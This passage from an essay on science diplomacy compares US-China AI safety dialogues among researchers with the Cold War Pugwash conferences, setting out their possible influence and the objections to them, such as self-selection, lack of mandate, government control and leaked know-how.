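Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that China became the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017. In 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no way to discuss nuclear policy apart from the first Pugwash conference. Another meeting of academics therefore adds less today than that conference did. A meeting of company engineers or government testers could add more, because they presumably have fewer chances to talk to their counterparts.

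The evidence that governments adopted scientists' ideas is weakest for the United States and China. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists at the Beijing dialogue had named five red lines eight months earlier, but none was about who may launch a nuclear weapon, and both governments had obvious reasons to agree anyway. Only the timing suggests that the scientists had any influence. Henry Kissinger, who discussed AI with Xi in 2023, had much better access than they did. He may well have had some influence on the official talks that followed, but he was a former secretary of state, not a scientist.

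In one documented case, Singapore's prime minister cited the Singapore Consensus as a foundation for his incident reporting pilot. But Singapore organised the Consensus and is not one of the two rivals. Scientists have also used each other's work. For example, Bengio and colleagues cited the Bucknall paper to describe safety research as an "area of mutual interest".

Kubbig lists three conditions for the success of Pugwash: an important subject raised at the right moment, lasting networks, and a deliberate search for common interests. The official talks of 2026 may have provided the right moment. Lasting networks are less certain, since none of the American developers' staff who attended the second Singapore exchange had contributed to the first. The Soviet scientist who changed his mind in 1964 did so after several meetings in a year.

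### The case against such meetings

Sceptics say that the scientists who attend such meetings are self-selected, so a government learns little from their agreement. Pugwash faced a harsher version of this complaint. Some critics saw scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, and others called the organisation a communist front.

Organisers do best to invite people who disagree. American scientists had an effect because their Soviet colleagues arrived unconvinced. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement attracted the attention of Soviet leaders. Participants in an AI meeting might similarly learn more from one engineer who thinks the risks are exaggerated than from ten more who share the organisers' view.

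Another objection is that scientists have no mandate, so they can agree to anything without having to carry it out. Closer ties to government help only up to a point. Canadian Government Executive describes an "autonomy dilemma" for which it offers no easy solution. Independent participants think more freely, but officials may not know or trust them, while a group with many official ties can end up exchanging official positions.

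Both superpowers tried to control their scientists. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the State Department at one point forbade advisers to the American arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The Soviet government chose who could attend and watched what they said. China kept political control of its delegation. Yet Soviet scientists' ties to their government were also why anyone in Moscow listened to them. An AI researcher whom Beijing trusts may have to speak carefully in Singapore, but he can repeat what he heard to people who matter. Inviting such researchers is reasonable if the purpose of a meeting is influence, but less so if the purpose is to find out what participants really think.

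Meetings can also give governments an excuse to do nothing else. A minister who funds a conference can claim to be dealing with AI risk while leaving companies to release what they like. The 1972 treaty partly supports this worry, because it limited weapons that neither side had firm plans to build on a large scale while the number of Soviet warheads kept rising. Defenders would answer that the meetings cost little and that few governments would pass stricter laws without them. They are probably right about most governments. But the UN panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear it may be too late to act, so putting off action with a promise of more research can do harm.

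The last objection is that meetings leak know-how. The risk is real but easy to exaggerate, because far more knowledge spreads through ordinary business and research. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published a method that greatly advanced AI as a whole. A conference that discusses only published work adds little to that spread. The risk is greater when company staff describe how their own unreleased models fail.

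The United States accepted a similar risk in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safeguards are often harder to separate from the systems they protect. For example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers partly to make it safer, but the same training makes it more useful, so a rival who learned how to do it better would also get a better product.
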